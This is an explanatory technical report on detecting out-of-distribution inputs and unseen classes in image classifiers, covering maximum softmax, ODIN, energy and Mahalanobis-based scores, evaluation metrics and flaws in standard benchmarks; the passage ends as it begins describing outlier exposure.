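# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs and unseen classes in deep learning

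## The problem, its names and how detectors are measured

A neural network trained to read handwritten digits has ten possible answers, 0 to 9. If it is shown a photograph of a cat, it will still give one of the ten, often with high confidence. Out-of-distribution detection aims to flag such inputs so that the system can pass them to a person, fall back on a safe default or give no answer.

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Most experiments use a narrower definition, in which an OOD input belongs to a class absent from training.

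The cat comes from Lakshminarayanan's *Call for Papers* (2020) for a workshop on uncertainty and robustness in deep learning at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The same cat is on the previous year's page, ICML (2019). In 2019 the organisers asked for algorithms that keep working when the input data change, with OOD detection as their example, and for better confidence estimates, robustness to corrupted inputs, and applications such as self-driving cars and medical imaging. In 2020 they made detecting such changes a separate topic and added benchmarks for testing models under them. The 2021 call kept detection and added work on causal mechanisms. Pilzer's call for the *ECCV2026 workshop on uncertainty quantification* (2026), at a computer-vision conference, still lists OOD detection, alongside newer concerns such as hallucination in generative models.

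### Why a classifier cannot answer "none of these"

Layer by layer, a classifier turns the pixels of an image x into a list of numbers called the feature vector, h(x). A final linear layer turns the feature vector into one raw score for each of the K classes. These scores, f_1(x) to f_K(x), are the logits. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / (exp(f_1(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x)))

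Softmax outputs are positive and sum to one, so people read them as class probabilities. But they cover only the known classes, which leaves no probability for anything else. They also depend only on the differences between logits, so an input that matches every class weakly can get the same probabilities as one that matches a single class strongly. For example, if three classes have logits 5, 2 and 0, softmax gives the first class about 95%. Subtracting 6 from every logit makes all three negative, but the first class still gets 95%.

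The exponential makes this worse by turning a small lead in the logits into a large lead in probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The classifier gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%.

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) explain in *Open-Set Recognition* that the probability a classifier gives each label assumes that the true label is one of the known ones. A detector has to provide a score for whether that assumption holds.

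One could add an eleventh class, "other", and train it on pictures of everything that isn't a digit. The paper that introduced the detector ODIN, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), gives the usual objection: there is no end to such pictures, and a network that handled them all correctly might have to be enormous. (Training on a mere sample of them turns out to work better than this objection suggests.)

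### Neighbouring tasks and two kinds of shift

Several research communities work on versions of this problem, and their names for it overlap. In open-set recognition, a model must reject inputs from unknown classes and classify those from known classes correctly. In an example from *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (2023), a model trained only on the digits 0 and 1 must distinguish them and reject a 2 or a 3.

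According to Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, OOD detection and open-set recognition are the same problem for ordinary classifiers. The two fields differ mostly in their conventions. Open-set researchers typically split one dataset, training on six of its ten classes and testing on the other four, and they discourage the use of extra training data. OOD researchers train on one whole dataset, take their unfamiliar inputs from others, and allow sample outliers in training. Vaze and colleagues instead take OOD detection to cover every kind of change in the data, including changes in low-level image statistics, and reserve open-set recognition for new classes.

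Anomaly detection treats everything normal as a single group. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with a "not-hotdog" detector, which has to flag steaks, rice and cats but doesn't need to distinguish French hotdogs from American ones. Factory inspection is the typical use. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues add in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) that the training data for anomaly detection may already contain some unmarked anomalies, whereas the other tasks assume clean data. They also acknowledge that researchers use the names interchangeably.

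Misclassification detection looks for errors on known classes, such as a sloppy 4 that a digit classifier reads as a 9. It is a different problem from out-of-distribution detection, where the classifier might, for example, be given a picture of a cat and have no right answer available. The same scores are often used for both.

The kind of change in the input also matters. Suppose a classifier is trained to recognize dogs and cats. A blurred photograph of a dog is a covariate shift, because the image looks different but "dog" is still the correct label. A photograph of an okapi is a semantic shift, because it belongs to a class the model has never had. Most work on OOD detection targets semantic shift. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts the blurred dog as in-distribution, because a detector that flags every such image prevents the classifier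 from labeling any of them correctly.

Yang and colleagues mention medical imaging as one exception, because a hospital may want the model to refuse any input that departs from its training data, including blurred images. Whether an input counts as OOD therefore depends partly on what the model's owner expects it to handle, and can't be determined from the image alone.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

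A detector computes a detection score S(x) for each input x. The simplest score is the largest softmax probability. In this report, a higher score always means a more familiar input, though some papers, including one by Zhang and colleagues, use the opposite convention. The detector accepts x if S(x) ≥ τ and otherwise flags it as OOD. One can choose the threshold τ from ID data alone, for instance so that 95% of held-out ID inputs score at least τ.

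In theory, the best score is the ratio p_id(x)/p_ood(x), where p_id(x) is the density of ID inputs and p_ood(x) is the density of OOD inputs. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) points out that no other score detects more OOD inputs at the same rate of false alarms. But nobody knows p_ood for the inputs that a deployed system will receive. The best score also depends on which outliers appear, so a detector that works well on house numbers may do badly on pickup trucks.

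To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting one half. Suppose three ID inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD inputs score 0.7 and 0.3. The detector orders five of the six pairs correctly, missing only 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Guessing gives 50%. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale, which they called debatable, on which 90% and above is excellent and anything under 60% is a failure.

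The other common metric is FPR95, the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. A lower FPR95 is better.

Papers disagree about which group to call positive, and this changes what FPR95 measures. The definition above treats ID inputs as positive, as do the ODIN paper and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats OOD inputs as positive, as does *What Information Matters?* (2026). In these two papers, FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs.

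The two definitions can give very different values. If a detector scores 90% of OOD inputs below every ID input and the other 10% just like ID inputs, its FPR95 is 9.5% by the first definition and 50% by the second. The second value is higher because catching 95% of the OOD inputs means rejecting half of those that score like ID inputs, which also rejects half of the ID inputs. The AUROC is 95% under both definitions, since swapping the labels and reversing the scores leaves it unchanged.

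None of these figures reflects how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive, of which 100 are OOD, and the detector has an FPR95 of 60% by the first definition. It wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs, which is 495 false alarms. It catches 40 OOD inputs and misses 60, so about 7.5% of its 535 alarms are correct. A detector with an FPR95 of zero would catch all 100 but still raise the same 495 false alarms, so roughly five in six of its alarms would be false. With so many false alarms, someone who has to check each one by hand may soon stop checking.

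Test sets usually contain far more outliers than that. Hendrycks and colleagues used one OOD input for every five ID inputs, and at that ratio about 62% of the first detector's alarms would be correct. Some papers therefore add the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), where precision is the share of alarms that are correct. AUPR depends on how rare outliers are, so it reflects performance in deployment only if the test set has a realistic proportion of them.

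### The standard test sets

Most published comparisons use a handful of public image collections. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-100 has the same number in 100 classes. The two share no classes, but some are similar, such as trucks in CIFAR-10 and pickup trucks in CIFAR-100. SVHN consists of house numbers cropped from street photographs, which look nothing like the images in either CIFAR collection. ImageNet-1K has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of it. Zhang and colleagues pair these collections as follows, calling a test set near-OOD if it is hard to tell from the training data and far-OOD if it is easy.

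| Training data (ID) | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

Papers from 2026 still report results on all four training sets, *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) among them.

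For CIFAR, the near and far groups are based on what the images show. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for that, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. Near-OOD is therefore harder on ImageNet partly by construction, and a detector built on new principles might perform worst on a different set.

SSB-hard comes from Vaze and colleagues. ImageNet's classes form a tree, in which "elephant" sits under "mammal" and "mammal" under "vertebrate". For each candidate class outside the 1,000 training classes, they added up its tree distances to all the training classes. They put candidates with small totals in the hard set and those with large totals in an easy set.

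In the far group, iNaturalist shows 110 plant species, Textures shows surfaces with patterns such as stripes, and OpenImage-O contains varied photographs that human labellers judged to be OOD.

Many of these "unknown" images contain objects from known classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked 400 random images from each set for objects belonging to ImageNet-1K classes. Leaving unclear cases aside, they found such objects in 41.6% of the SSB-hard images, 25.6% of Textures, 4.9% of OpenImage-O and 2.5% of iNaturalist. For example, the stripes in Textures often belong to a zebra, which is a training class.

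Errors like these lower the scores of good models. In one test photograph, a flying fox, which belongs to no known class, hangs in front of some oranges, which are a known class. A strong classifier recognised the oranges with high confidence, so the benchmark recorded a missed outlier. A weaker classifier labelled the image "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, and the benchmark recorded a successful detection.

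If 41.6% of SSB-hard really is in-distribution, a perfect detector would score those images like any other ID input, so its AUROC would be only about 79%.

Bitterwolf and colleagues proposed NINCO as a remedy. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves and dropped any in which an object from a training class was at least partly visible. Some decisions depended on zoological details. For example, they included the northern elephant seal because it has no external ears and so cannot be a sea lion, which is a training class.

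A clean test set is not enough if the detector has already been exposed to its classes. Some methods train on outliers, many use them to tune settings, and all need them for the final test. If the same classes appear at more than one of these stages, the detector can learn what those classes look like. It may then recognise pickup trucks very well but be unable to flag unanticipated classes, which are the ones it is meant to detect. Zhang and colleagues report that several early papers, including the one on ODIN, tuned their settings on the test outliers. They also found that training and test outliers shared classes in the first version of OpenOOD.

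Their revised benchmark keeps the classes apart. To build training outliers for CIFAR, they started with the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet and removed 203 that were related to CIFAR's classes, leaving 597. They set aside 20 classes from Tiny ImageNet for tuning. They provide no training outliers for ImageNet-1K because they could not easily find images that didn't overlap with the test sets. Hendrycks and colleagues used a looser standard in 2018. They removed every image that also appears in CIFAR from their training outliers, but other images of the same kinds of object could remain.

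Pretraining can break the rule less obviously. One of the stronger models that Vaze and colleagues tested was a vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, which included the supposedly unseen classes.

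## Scores from a classifier's outputs: maximum softmax, ODIN and energy

The simplest detectors need only the logits that a classifier already computes. Each reduces the K logits to a single detection score, which loses some information.

### Maximum softmax probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the classifier's own confidence as the score:

S(x) = max_k p_k(x)

The maximum softmax probability can help detect unfamiliar inputs even when it is far too high for them, because a detector only needs familiar inputs to score higher than unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier gave random noise an average probability of 91%, but most real digits scored even higher, and the AUROC was 90%. A CIFAR-10 classifier gave scene photographs from the SUN dataset an average probability of 72%, although they matched none of its classes, and the AUROC was still 95%. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded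 that the softmax probability is misleading as a measure of confidence but useful for ranking inputs.

The ranking was worse when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the training data. A text classifier trained on 15 of the 20 subjects in a collection of newsgroup posts had an AUROC of 75% when the other five were used as OOD data. A model trained to label parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* articles separated those articles from tweets with an AUROC of 80%, but the AUROC was only 61% for weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's. On the weblogs, the model gave its predicted labels an average probability of 93%.

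The same score separated a CIFAR-10 classifier's correct answers from its mistakes with an AUROC of 93%. A low score can therefore mean either an unfamiliar input or a familiar one that is hard to classify.

### How ODIN works

Liang, Li and Srikant introduced ODIN in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. It keeps the maximum softmax probability but adds temperature scaling and a small change to the image.

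Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T before applying the softmax:

S(x; T) = max_i exp(f_i(x)/T) / (exp(f_1(x)/T) + … + exp(f_K(x)/T))

Setting the temperature T to 1 gives the ordinary softmax. A larger T makes the probabilities more equal without changing which class has the highest probability. In most of the ODIN experiments, the best value of T was 1,000, the largest tried.

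To see what such a large temperature does, divide the top and bottom of the fraction by the largest exponential. The score becomes 1 divided by the sum of exp(−(f_max − f_j)/T) over all classes j, where f_max is the largest logit. When T is much larger than the gaps between logits, exp(−u) is close to 1 − u, so

S(x; T) ≈ (1/K) × (1 + (f_max − f_mean)/T)

where f_mean is the average of all K logits. Every score is now close to 1/K, but K and T are the same for every input. The ranking therefore depends only on the gap between the top logit and the mean logit.

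Raising the temperature can reverse the order of two inputs. Suppose one image has logits (10, 8, 0) and another has (10, 7, 7). At a temperature of 1, the maximum softmax probability is 0.88 for the first image and 0.91 for the second. At a large temperature, the score depends mainly on the gap between the top logit and the mean logit. This gap is 4 for the first image and 2 for the second, so the first image scores higher.

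Liang, Li and Srikant found a similar pattern in real images. For a photograph of a dog, the "dog" logit was high, the "cat" logit was slightly lower, and the "truck" logit was far lower. An OOD image also had one high logit, but the others were close together. The ordinary softmax lowers the dog photograph's score because dogs resemble cats, and a high temperature largely removes this effect. Raising T above about 100 made little further difference, as the approximation predicts.

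Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed a detector that uses this gap directly, without a temperature. They found that the lowest logits of ID and OOD images overlap heavily, so their preferred version averages over only the highest few.

ODIN's other step changes each pixel value by a small amount ε:

x' = x − ε × sign(−∇ log S(x; T))

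The gradient ∇ log S measures how the score changes with each pixel. The two minus signs cancel, so the formula moves every pixel in the direction that raises the score. Adversarial attacks use the same kind of calculation to lower a classifier's confidence in the correct class, whereas ODIN uses it to raise confidence in the class the classifier already predicts.

For small ε, log S rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient's components. Liang, Li and Srikant observed that this sum tends to be larger for ID images than for OOD images, even when both start with the same score. The step therefore tends to separate ID and OOD scores. If ε is too large, the approximation fails and detection gets worse.

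The detector then compares S(x'; T) with the threshold. The classifier labels accepted images in their original form, so its accuracy doesn't change. ODIN adds one gradient calculation and a second pass through the network for every input.

ODIN's best-known result is a reduction in FPR95 from 34.7% with the maximum softmax to 4.3%. The test used DenseNet, an image-classification network, trained on CIFAR-10. The OOD images were small random crops from Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 ImageNet classes. Other tests in the same paper gave smaller gains. With WideResNet, FPR95 on the same crops fell from 38.9% to 23.4%. When DenseNet was trained on CIFAR-100 and had to detect CIFAR-10 images, FPR95 fell only from 81.8% to 81.4%.

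### Objections to ODIN's results

One objection to ODIN is that it was tuned on outliers from the same sources used to test it. For each source, the ODIN paper set aside 1,000 images, chose the T and ε that gave the lowest FPR95 on them, and tested on the rest. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, stressed that the outliers available for tuning may differ from those a system meets in use. They proposed a test with three separate datasets, one for the familiar data, one for the outliers used in tuning, and one for the outliers in the final test.

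Experiments in the ODIN paper's appendix partly address this by tuning on one source of outliers and testing on the others. For the cropped Tiny ImageNet patches, tuning on random noise gave the same 4.3%, and the worst choice of tuning set gave 6.6%. So tuning on the matching source can't explain the headline figure. But every setting was still tuned on some set of outliers, and the natural-image sources were all cropped or shrunken photographs.

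Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, removed outliers from the tuning altogether. They fixed T at 1,000 and chose the ε that most increased the scores of held-out ID images. They also changed the classifier itself, to separate out the softmax's built-in assumption that the input is ID. By the rules of conditional probability,

p(class y, given ID) = p(class y and ID) / p(ID)

where every term also depends on the image. If an odd image has a 10% chance of being ID and a 9% chance of being an ID dog, the softmax should report "dog" with 90% confidence. The 9% would be a much better detection score.

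Hsu and colleagues built each logit as a fraction, f_i(x) = h_i(x)/g(x), and trained the network with the usual loss, hoping that h_i would behave like the numerator in the formula above and g like the denominator. Nothing in the training guarantees this. In their preferred version, h_i is the cosine similarity between the feature vector and a learned vector for class i, and the detection score is the largest h_i. The method requires training a new classifier, so unlike ODIN it isn't post-hoc.

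The table gives FPR95 in percent for DenseNet, converted from the detection rates that Hsu and colleagues report.

| Training data | OOD test set | Maximum softmax | ODIN, tuned on outliers | ODIN, no outliers | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 52.6 | 7.6 | 48.1 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 59.5 | 13.8 | 51.3 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 77.7 | 57.4 | 40.6 | 6.7 |
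| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 81.1 | 29.4 | 64.7 | 23.0 |

Without outliers to tune on, ODIN lost most of its advantage on CIFAR-10. On the cropped patches behind the headline result, its FPR95 was 52.2%, slightly worse than the maximum softmax at 50.0%. The comparison with tuned ODIN isn't exact, because those figures come from an earlier paper that trained its own networks, which may be why ODIN does better without outliers in one row. Hsu and colleagues' search may also account for some of the loss, because its smallest ε was larger than the value that had worked best in the original paper.

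Generalized ODIN did much better on these test sets, but not when the only change was new classes. Hsu and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 173 kinds of object and tested it on photographs of 172 others. Both versions of ODIN were worse than the maximum softmax at detecting the new classes, with an AUROC of 69.9% for ODIN and 69.8% for Generalized ODIN, compared with 75.1% for the softmax. They were better at detecting sketches of the *known* classes, which are a change of style and so a covariate shift. There, ODIN had an AUROC of 80.7% and Generalized ODIN 84.5%, compared with 75.5% for the softmax.

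Image-processing artefacts are another reason to doubt the early results. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, so researchers have to shrink or crop larger photographs to match. Crude shrinking methods skip some pixels, which leaves jagged edges and false patterns known as aliasing. A detector can flag images by these artefacts alone, regardless of the objects shown. *CSI* (2020) identified such noise in the ODIN paper's resized versions of ImageNet and LSUN (a collection of scene photographs) and introduced corrected test sets. *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) likewise reports that simple linear interpolation made OOD images easy to detect, and uses a smoother method instead.

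*Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) describes a test in which the same LSUN photographs were shrunk in several ways. Results for the leading detectors varied widely with the resizing method. Nearest-neighbour interpolation, the crudest method, gave unusually low false-positive rates.

This criticism applies to the resized sets, while the 4.3% figure comes from cropped patches. But those patches were also easy to detect, because a small crop may show only a piece of wall or fur, whereas a CIFAR image shows a whole object. Liang, Li and Srikant measured the statistical distance between each test set and CIFAR-100, and got 0.41 for the cropped patches and 0.088 for the resized versions of the same photographs. They also found that detection generally became easier as this distance grew.

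### Maximum logit and energy

The softmax does not depend on the overall level of the logits, with or without temperature scaling. Inputs with logits (10, 8, 0) and (4, 2, −6) both have a maximum softmax probability of 0.88, and no choice of temperature T can separate them, even though the first input's larger top logit indicates much stronger evidence for its top class.

The simplest way to keep this information is to use the largest logit as the score, which gives 10 and 4. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) recommended this in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* for classifiers with hundreds of classes. Many of those classes look alike, so the classifier may split its probability among several of them even for a familiar photograph, which makes the maximum softmax low.

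On CIFAR-10, which has ten fairly distinct classes, the maximum logit raised the average AUROC by only 0.14 points. With a classifier for 365 kinds of scene, it raised the average from 76.0% to 85.8%. Much of that gain came from artificial images of blobs, where AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On photographs of scene types absent from training, AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses all the logits:

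S(x) = T × log(exp(f_1(x)/T) + … + exp(f_K(x)/T))

The name comes from a similar formula for free energy in physics. Liu and colleagues define the energy as minus this score, so a familiar input has low energy and a high score. With T = 1, the two inputs above score 10.1 and 4.1. The score is at least as large as the maximum logit and exceeds it by at most log K, so it works as a smooth version of the maximum logit.

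It also has a simple relation to the maximum softmax. At T = 1,

log(max_k p_k(x)) = f_max(x) − S(x)

For the first input this is 10 − 10.13, and for the second 4 − 4.13. Both equal the logarithm of 0.88. Familiar inputs tend to have a higher top logit and a higher energy score than unfamiliar ones, and the subtraction cancels much of that difference. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number from SVHN had maximum softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

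"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" tested a WideResNet on six OOD sets. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the average FPR95 was 51.0% for maximum softmax, 35.7% for ODIN and 33.0% for energy. With CIFAR-100, it was 80.4%, 74.6% and 73.6%. Energy did slightly better than ODIN without the extra pass or any tuning.

The gain on CIFAR-10 looks much smaller in AUROC, which rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On SVHN and Textures, energy improved FPR95 but lowered AUROC, so it helped at the one threshold that FPR95 measures without ranking those inputs better overall. The FPR95 advantage also doesn't hold for every network. When Liang, Hou and colleagues repeated the comparison with a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, energy did worse, with an average FPR95 of 48.3% compared with 37.2% for the maximum softmax.

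Temperature has a different effect here than in ODIN. As T approaches zero, the energy score approaches the maximum logit. At very large T it is close to T × log K plus the mean logit, so it ranks inputs by their mean logit alone. Liang, Hou and colleagues observed that ID and OOD inputs often have similar mean logits, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that raising T makes energy worse. They recommend T = 1. (They also trained classifiers to widen the energy gap, using sample outliers.)

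### Does energy measure how common an input is?

Liu and colleagues also argued that energy is tied to the probability density of the inputs, which would make it more than a convenient formula. Suppose that the logits define a joint density over images and labels:

p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

Here Z is the total of exp(f_y(x)) over all possible images and labels, which makes the density sum to one. Adding up over the labels gives the density of the image alone, and taking logarithms gives

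log p(x) = S(x) − log Z

with T = 1. Nobody can compute Z for realistic images. But it is the same for every input, so, as *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) notes, leaving it out doesn't affect detection. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) gives the same derivation as a reason for preferring energy to other scores.

This p(x) need not be the density of the training images, even though the algebra is right. Classifiers normally train with the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y(x) for the correct label y, which depends only on differences between logits. Adding 100 to every logit for one image would leave the network's predictions and loss unchanged but raise that image's energy score by 100. The network could add a different amount for each image, and training doesn't determine these amounts. Unlike log Z, which is the same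 for every input, they can change the ranking.

Burapacheep and Li (2024) prove in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* that energy need not reflect the log-density. Li also co-wrote the ODIN and energy papers.

Liu and colleagues point out that each training step raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the rest. If we treat the logits as free to move, these changes sum to zero, so the mean logit doesn't change. But the energy score depends mostly on the largest logit, and it rises whenever the correct class already has a probability above one half. This is a reason to expect high scores for training images and others like them. It doesn't guarantee low scores for unfamiliar images, which aren't included in the loss, so the evidence for energy as a detector is mainly experimental.

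*TriScore* (2026), a detector that combines energy with two other signals, tries to remove some of this freedom. Some classes get larger logits than others whatever the image, so it subtracts each class's average logit on ID data before computing the energy. This removes a fixed bias for each class, but not a shift that varies from image to image.

Burapacheep and Li retrained the classifier with all feature vectors scaled to length one, so that they lie on a sphere, and modelled each class as a cluster around its own central direction. If the features follow that model and the classes are equally common, the energy formula equals the log-density plus a constant. With ImageNet-1K as the training data, their average FPR95 on far-OOD sets was 15.3%, against 38.4% for energy on an ordinary classifier. On NINCO, the hand-checked near-OOD set, it was 48.2% against 60.6%. The new training may account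 for part of these gains. The density is over feature vectors, not images, so an okapi that the network maps to the same features as a horse gets the same score.

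## Methods that use training features, sample outliers or text labels

A ResNet-34 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 computes 512 features for each image but only ten logits. Some detectors therefore use the features, which may contain information that the logits lose. Others add information from outside the training set, either sample outliers or text labels.

### Distance from the training features

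Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, scored an input by how far its feature vector lies from those of the training images. They computed the mean feature vector μ_k of each class and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary around their class means and is the same for every class. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

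S(x) = −min_k (h(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_k)

The covariance matters because some features vary much more than others. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 0.25, and the class mean is (0, 0). The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. A difference of 2 is one standard deviation in the first feature and four in the second.

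Lee and colleagues justified the method with a known result in statistics. If the features of every class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, the class probabilities are a softmax of linear scores, which is what a classifier's last layer computes. The features of a softmax classifier might therefore be Gaussian, but they need not be, because other distributions lead to the same formula. As evidence that they are, Lee and colleagues showed that assigning each image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the softmax.

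They also added two refinements. One changes each pixel slightly to raise the score, as ODIN does. The other takes a weighted sum of distances computed at several layers of the network. The table shows their results, in percent, for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers from SVHN.

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 89.9 | 67.5 |
| ODIN | 96.7 | 13.5 |
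| Mahalanobis, final features only | 93.9 | 45.5 |
| Mahalanobis with pixel changes | 98.3 | 7.7 |
| Mahalanobis with both refinements | 99.1 | 3.6 |

The basic distance was better than the maximum softmax but worse than ODIN. It beat ODIN only with the refinements, which needed tuning. For each pair of datasets, Lee and colleagues used 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the same OOD source as the test, and trained a small classifier on them to choose the weight of each layer.

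They also tried tuning on adversarial images (familiar images altered slightly to fool the classifier) instead of real outliers. For the CIFAR-10 network in the table, the AUROC was still 95.5%. But for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on LSUN scenes, it fell from 98.2% to 82.3%, barely above ODIN's 81.9% with the same tuning. Later work has mostly dropped the extra layers and uses only the final features.

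### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance often detects near-OOD inputs poorly. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) examined a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. They split the distance into contributions from each direction in feature space. In the 120 directions where the features varied most, OOD images were farther from the class means than ID images. In the remaining directions, the two groups had similar distances, but these directions still contributed much of the total and obscured the difference.

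Their remedy is to fit one more Gaussian to the whole training set, ignoring the class labels, and subtract the distance to it:

S(x) = −min_k (MD_k(x) − MD_0(x))

Here MD_k is the squared distance to class k and MD_0 is the squared distance to the overall Gaussian. Suppose two equally common classes have means at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and both features have variance 1 within each class. Over the whole training set, the first feature has variance 10 and the second has variance 1. An image at (3, 3) matches the second class on the feature that separates the classes but is unusual on the other. An image at (0, 0) falls midway between the classes. Both images have a squared distance of 9 to the nearest class mean. Subtracting their squared distances to the overall Gaussian, 9.9 and 0, gives relative distances of −0.9 and 9, so only the image between the classes looks unfamiliar.

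However, subtraction would also give −0.9 for an image at (3, 100), even though that image is far from everything in the training set. The method suits inputs that resemble the training data in most respects but differ in the features that distinguish the classes.

On the CIFAR-100 network, the AUROC rose from 74.9% to 81.0%, but the maximum softmax already reached 80.1%. The largest gain without pretraining was from 53.1% to 69.0%, on a benchmark of genetic sequences where the maximum softmax reached 66.5%. On that benchmark, the ordinary distance got worse as the classifier improved, with its AUROC falling from 66.2% early in training to 53.1% by the end.

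Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and found that the ordinary distance did slightly better than the relative one, at 94.4% against 93.1%. They suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the features that don't help separate the classes, so the subtraction has little left to correct.

### Mahalanobis++

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traced a different problem to the lengths of the feature vectors. If each class followed the fitted Gaussian, its feature vectors would all have nearly the same length. In SwinV2, a widely used vision transformer, the lengths varied far more than that, both within and between classes. Images with short feature vectors got small distances even when they were OOD, so the detector accepted many OOD images.

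This also explains why a detector may accept a plain black image as a normal photograph. Such an image produces weak activations in many networks, which make a short feature vector. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests with artificial images of this kind and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of the images. With SwinV2, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance failed ten of the tests.

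Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. With this change, the same network failed none of the 17 tests. Across 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD test sets, the average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. The relative Mahalanobis distance had an average FPR95 of 41.8%, or 38.9% with normalised features. On NINCO, FPR95 for the base-size SwinV2 fell from 58.2% to 31.3%.

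Normalisation failed to help three of the 44 networks. One was a vision transformer whose feature lengths already roughly matched the Gaussian model, and its FPR95 rose from 25.7% to 28.3%. This supports Müller and Hein's explanation, under which normalisation should not help such a network. Near-OOD detection also remained difficult. With SwinV2, the normalised distance still accepted 62.0% of SSB-hard images, though many images in that set contain known objects.

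### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) used distances from class means before Lee and colleagues did. It introduced OpenMax, an early open-set method that measures how far an image's logit vector is from the mean logit vector of each class. For each class, OpenMax fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the 20 largest distances from the mean among the class's correctly classified training images. It uses this distribution to estimate how likely a new image is to be too far from the mean to belong to the class.

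OpenMax then lowers the image's ten highest logits according to these probabilities and adds the amount it removes to the logit of an extra "unknown" class. If the top logit is 10 and the image has an 80% chance of being an outlier for that class, up to 8 moves to "unknown". OpenMax then applies a softmax over all K + 1 classes and rejects the image if "unknown" is the most probable class or if the highest probability is too low.

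Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 50,000 images from familiar ImageNet classes, 15,000 images from 360 other classes and 15,000 artificial images made to fool a classifier. It handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than a softmax with a threshold, a gain of about 4%. They acknowledged that OpenMax was unlikely to reject a new class that differs only slightly from a known one, such as another kind of shark. In *MetaMax*, Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022) later reported better results by modelling the logit vectors directly, without class means.

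### Outlier exposure

A classifier trained only on familiar images never has to lower its confidence on anything else. Outlier exposure gives it a reason to. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on two kinds of data at once, labelled ID examples (x, y) and unlabelled sample outliers x':

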